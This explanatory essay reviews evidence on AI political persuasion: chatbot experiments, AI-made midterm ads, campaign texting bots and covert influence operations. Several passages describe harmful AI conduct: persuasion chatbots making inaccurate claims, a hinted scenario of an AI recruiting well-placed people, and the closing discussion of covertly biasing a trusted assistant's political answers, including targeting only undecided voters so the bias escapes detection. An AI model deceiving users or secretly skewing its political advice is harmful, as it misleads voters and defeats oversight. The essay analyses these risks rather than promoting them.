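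When the conversation was about policy, chatbots arguing for Kamala Harris moved Trump supporters nearly 4 points towards her, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. Chatbots arguing for Donald Trump moved Harris supporters 2.3 points towards him. These effects are much smaller than the 13 points in the contest with debaters and canvassers, probably because people have firmer opinions about presidential candidates than a single policy. They are still large for a campaign. *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find* (Myers and Rosenbluth, 2025) reports that a short conversation was about four times as persuasive as recent presidential television advertisements. About one voter in 25 in the United States, and one in ten in Canada and Poland, said they had switched to the chatbot's candidate.

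The chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones, according to an AI fact-checking tool. The comparison with television advertisements is indirect, because Lin and colleagues took the advertisements' effect from earlier experiments with different participants.

### Chatbots against campaign advertisements

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tried to compare AI models directly with campaign videos in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. The Yale researchers recruited 19,145 people for two studies. In the first, some people watched a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds, some chatted with one of four models from 2025, and a control group watched something unrelated to politics or saw a blank page.

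A technical fault spoiled half of the comparison, because the video against a higher minimum wage also appeared as a blank page. The researchers replaced the missing result with one from an earlier study, adjusted to match the new participants. The table shows how much each method raised the share of people who agreed with its position.

| Position | Chatbots | Campaign video |
|---|---|---|
| For letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition | 20.3 points | 13.5 points |
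| Against a $15 minimum wage | 13.6 points | 5.9 points (earlier study, adjusted) |

The tuition result is stronger evidence because both groups took part in the same experiment. The second study tested newer models but did not include video, so most of the evidence comparing AI with advertisements comes from older models.

The chatbots also had more time and typically wrote 614 words per conversation, while a one-minute video has room for perhaps 150 spoken words. A campaign can reasonably compare the two because it has to choose between them. But the result doesn't show that the chatbots were more skilful than the people who made the video, because a person typing in the same chat window might also have beaten the video.

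These figures also look larger than most others in this field because of how the researchers measured persuasion. Participants answered immediately, on a five-point scale, and anyone who moved from "neither" to "agree" counted as fully persuaded. The video's 13.5 points is far more than any campaign could expect from a commercial aired on television.

The study also casts some doubt on claim density as a general explanation for AI persuasion. Chen and colleagues told half of the chatbots to rely on facts, the instruction that had worked best in the British experiments, but this brought no overall gain. In the second study, it raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 points but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. People's opinions didn't change more in conversations with more sources and numbers, but they did in conversations where the chatbot urged them to do something, such as call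 a representative. That may be because chatbots suggest action mainly to people who already seem convinced.

An earlier paper by the same group, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla, Le and colleagues, 2025), tried to estimate what such effects would be worth to a real campaign. The researchers asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a video's 16-point effect would remain a day after people saw it as an unskippable YouTube advertisement. Simon reports the paper's cost estimates as $48 to $75 per persuaded voter for chatbots and $100 for traditional methods, including the cost of reaching people. A chatbot's words cost almost nothing to produce, so a saving of only 25% to 52% suggests that most of the money is spent on getting people to read them.

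### $187 million of AI-made advertisements

Campaigns spent most of their visible AI budget on advertisements rather than conversations. NDTV's *AI-Generated Political Ads Flood US Midterms, Raising Deepfake Concerns* (2026) reports that the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-made advertisements in the 2024 election cycle. The group's estimate for 2026 rose from about $20 million in May to just under $80 million in early September and $137 million in October. KMUW's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reports a post-election estimate of at least $187 million, with over 90% of the money supporting Republicans.

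These totals cover many kinds of ads. Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) counts any ad "generated or enhanced" with AI, which its researchers identify through disclaimers, news reports and their own viewing. They think the count is too low, because 78% of the spending they had identified by September was on ads with no AI disclaimer. Some of the ads were deepfakes, realistic videos of people doing things they never did. Others only used AI to improve the pictures, according to Salon's *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI-generated political ads* (2026). Ads of the second kind might be no more or less persuasive than ads made without AI.

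Strategists from both parties told KMUW that the advertisements had not made much difference. Basil Smikle, a Democrat, thought many were too absurd to work. One ad showed a Michigan Senate candidate and three other left-wing politicians dressed as ancient Greeks and hiding in a Trojan horse. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican, couldn't recall a memorable one but considered them useful for reinforcing a campaign's themes. A Texas voter recalled only thinking "this is so clearly fake".

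Strategists' impressions are weak evidence, especially as most political advertisements have little effect however they are made. AI also made these advertisements quicker and possibly cheaper to produce, so a campaign could benefit from using it even if its advertisements were no more persuasive than before. Persuasion may not have been the main aim either. UA.News' *US identifies 220 AI-assisted political ads* (2026) summarises a New York University study, which suggests that such advertisements are probably better at mobilising supporters and raising money than at changing votes.

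### Text messages that few people answer

Chatbots that text voters are closer to what the laboratory studies tested. The campaign or a contractor gives a model approved material about the candidate, and the model answers whatever the voter asks. The best-known result comes from Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in a strongly Republican part of West Virginia. CBS News reports that his campaign sent 23,000 texts and about 400 people had a conversation with the chatbot.

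Other figures are similar or lower. Vector Political, a Democratic firm, gave CBS News its totals for the year, and Wisconsin Public Radio reported the totals for Defend Our Courts, a group that supported a candidate for the state's supreme court.

| Sender | Texts or recipients | Conversations or replies | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsi's campaign | 23,000 | About 400 | 1.7% |
| Vector Political | Over 3 million | Over 35,000 | About 1.2% |
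| Defend Our Courts | Over 1.1 million | Over 10,000 | About 0.9% |

In July, KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026) had reported a much higher response rate for Vector, 5% to 10%. Vector's own totals don't match that rate unless most people received several texts each.

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026), an essay that treats the midterms as evidence against powerful AI persuasion, cites the 1.7% from Parsi's campaign and adds that 10% to 20% of those people stayed for an hour or more. But the 10% to 20% is a general claim by Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector, about people who reply to his firm's chatbots. KERA News reported it as the share who exchanged at least ten texts, which takes much less than an hour.

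If both figures are right, 1,700 of every 100,000 people who receive a text would reply, and 170 to 340 would stay for an hour. The campaign would gain 68 votes if, generously, all 1,700 responded like the Americans in Lin and colleagues' experiment and one in 25 switched. Ordinary contact with 100,000 voters would gain 125 votes, based on Kalla and Broockman's best guess of one vote per 800 people.

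But the low response rate is weak evidence of how persuasive the chatbots were. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, told KERA News that a person almost always writes and sends the first message, and that the AI takes over only when someone answers. If so, most of the 98% who ignored the text were ignoring a message written by a person. The reports also don't compare the chatbots with volunteers texting similar voters, and volunteers might have received even fewer replies.

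Convos, a company that supplies these chatbots, also scores each voter from 0, for someone who despises the candidate, to 100, for an eager supporter. The campaign uses the scores to decide whom to contact again. Parsi personally phoned people whom the chatbot had marked as strongly opposed to him. The conversations can therefore help a campaign predict who is worth a visit, much as Working America's early experiments did.

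Some people who reply tell the chatbot a lot. Santalucia describes a woman who knew she was talking to a "digital assistant", wrote to it for 30 to 45 minutes, and then began a story about her parents' racism that she said she had never told anyone. A vendor chose this anecdote, but it fits the week-long texting experiment, in which people trusted the AI partly because it seemed to listen.

### Persuasion that polls might miss

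Tadepalli argues, mainly from the election result, that AI messages did not change many minds late in the campaign. If they had, the polls would have missed part of the shift, and Republicans, who paid for most of the AI-made advertisements, should have done better than their polls. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

Pew Research Center's *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (2026) compared polls with results in 27 races for governor and senator. The polls understated the Democratic margin by about 4 points on average, and by at least 2 points in 23 of the races. Pew thought it was far too early to identify the cause. Strength In Numbers' *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* (2026) attributes most of the error to the turnout models pollsters use to estimate who will vote. In this account, pollsters reached a politically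 representative group of people but wrongly left some of them out of the final figures.

A polling error this large could easily hide a modest effect of AI in either direction. Polls have typically missed by about 2.8 points since 1998, according to Strength In Numbers. Suppose AI-made advertisements improved the Republican margin by half a point everywhere after the last polls. Democrats, who beat their polls by 4 points, would have beaten them by 4.5 without the advertisements, but nobody could tell from the result whether the advertisements had that effect.

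The timing of the spending also weakens the argument. The Wesleyan researchers had identified about 73% of the final spending total by October. If an advertisement changed someone's vote in September, an October poll would already have recorded the change, so the change wouldn't appear as a polling error. Republicans might also have lost by more without the advertisements, in a year when Pew found deep dissatisfaction with Trump even among some of his own voters.

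The midterms are evidence against very large effects, because Republicans would probably have noticed if AI-made advertisements had moved voters by ten points. But advertisements are a poor test of the effects chatbots had in the laboratory, because viewers can't ask an advertisement questions. Simon notes that in the British "levers" experiments, conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than single messages, depending on the model.

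A randomised test would be more informative, but randomising who receives a text would require a very large sample. If 1.7% of people reply and 4% of those switch, the average effect on everyone texted is 0.068 percentage points, and a campaign would need more than 8 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The campaign could instead wait until people reply, then randomly give half of them a political conversation and half a conversation about something else, as Broockman and Kalla did on doorsteps in Miami. Detecting a 4-point effect among those people would take only about 2,450 in each group, provided they all answered a later survey. Vector alone had 35,000 conversations, so a few firms could probably run this test.

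### Influence operations and how far they spread

A covert influence operation uses fake identities to spread political messages, often on behalf of a government. Its operators can lie more freely than a campaign can, and they don't need to label anything. They still have to attract attention, and the early evidence suggests that AI didn't help much with that. In 2024, OpenAI began publishing reports on operations that used ChatGPT, including some from Russia, China and Iran. Tadepalli notes that none of the five operations in the first report scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale.

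That scale, which the analyst Ben Nimmo devised in 2020, grades how far an operation's messages travel. In the lowest category, messages stay within one community on one platform. In the second, they appear on several platforms without spreading there, or reach several communities on one platform. In the third they spread across several platforms, in the fourth they reach the mainstream press, and in the fifth they reach celebrities. The sixth is for operations that provoke a policy response or call for violence.

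Some of the operations in OpenAI's reports had so little audience that they used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts. Writing comments was probably never the hardest part of running such an operation. A model can produce a convincing comment in seconds, but almost nobody will see it if it comes from a new account with no followers.

OpenAI's first report is a poor guide to 2026 because the operations it describes used much older models. OpenAI can also report only the operations it finds. Its reports could overstate the problem if operations that attract attention are easier to find, but they could also understate it, because skilled operators may avoid detection or run an openly released model on their own computers.

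The Breakout Scale also measures reach rather than persuasion. An operator who spent months persuading one official to leak a document might stay in the lowest category, while an absurd post that millions of people shared to mock it could score much higher without convincing anyone. The scale suits propaganda meant for a mass audience, but it would miss most scenarios in which an AI needs help from a few well-placed people.

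Tadepalli adds that he sees many automated accounts on social media but no sign that they change minds. He mentions hundreds of fake accounts that posted in favour of letting Nvidia sell chips to China, and doubts that they convinced anyone. He may be right, but he might not see the effect if there were one, because people rarely say that a stranger's post changed their minds and don't recognise successful fake accounts as fake.

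### Winning attention, or already having it

Tadepalli, Simon and Linch all accept that AI did well in experiments but doubt that it has comparable influence outside them. Tadepalli calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because participants volunteer their time, may not hold strong beliefs, and treat the chatbot as a trustworthy source by default. Simon thinks getting someone's attention is harder than being persuasive. Linch ranks current systems below the median professional persuader, mainly because of an overall impression that AI has had limited effects in the world, which Linch trusts more than the experiments.

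Much of the disagreement comes from Linch's broad definition of persuasion, since the contest with debaters measured only what happened after a conversation had begun. A chatbot can argue better than a champion debater and still be worse at getting people to listen than a good door-to-door fundraiser, who has to keep people from closing the door before she can make her case.

Reach and persuasiveness multiply each other, so a campaign that doubled either one would double the votes it gains. But reach has much more room to improve. If 17% of people replied to a text instead of 1.7%, the campaign in the earlier example would gain 680 votes rather than 68. To become ten times more persuasive, the chatbot would have to convert 40% of the people it talks to, which is implausible in a national election.

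A trusted assistant already has the attention that a campaign struggles to get, because voters start the conversations themselves. A June 2026 Pew survey cited in States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) found that about half of American adults use chatbots and roughly a quarter use them daily. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports that 15% of voters planned to get political information from chatbots, based on a May survey of 1,892 people by the polling firm Change Research. That is 15,000 of every 100,000 voters, nearly nine times as many as replied to Parsi's texts. If a chatbot's hidden bias changed the vote of one in 25 of those voters, the favored candidate would gain 600 votes.

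The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a Los Angeles voter named Taylor who asked Claude about her ballot. Claude first gave her links to voter guides, but when she asked how to help stop the Republican candidate for mayor, it advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than another challenger. This isn't evidence of manipulation, because the advice served a goal that Taylor had stated. But Taylor had asked for the recommendation, and campaigns can't count on voters asking for the texts they send.

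The laboratory results probably apply better to people who consult an assistant than to people who receive unwanted texts, because those who consult one are willing to read its answers and tend to trust them. Still, most people who ask an assistant where to vote don't want a 14-minute debate. An assistant may also have little influence unless someone instructs it to argue for one side. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), people who discussed a topic with a model were 3.5 percentage points more likely to agree with its position afterward than people who had no conversation. Instructions to argue for one side greatly strengthened the effect, while liberal-leaning models without such instructions had no detectable effect.

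Chen and colleagues worry that someone could gain control of an assistant that people already rely on for political advice and bias its answers. Such a person would need little persuasive talent, since the model would write the arguments and people already use the assistant. The main difficulty would be keeping the bias secret. Researchers can ask an assistant the same question thousands of times and compare the answers, and people who use rival assistants can notice when one keeps recommending a different candidate. A bias that appeared only for undecided voters in a few close districts would be much harder to find.
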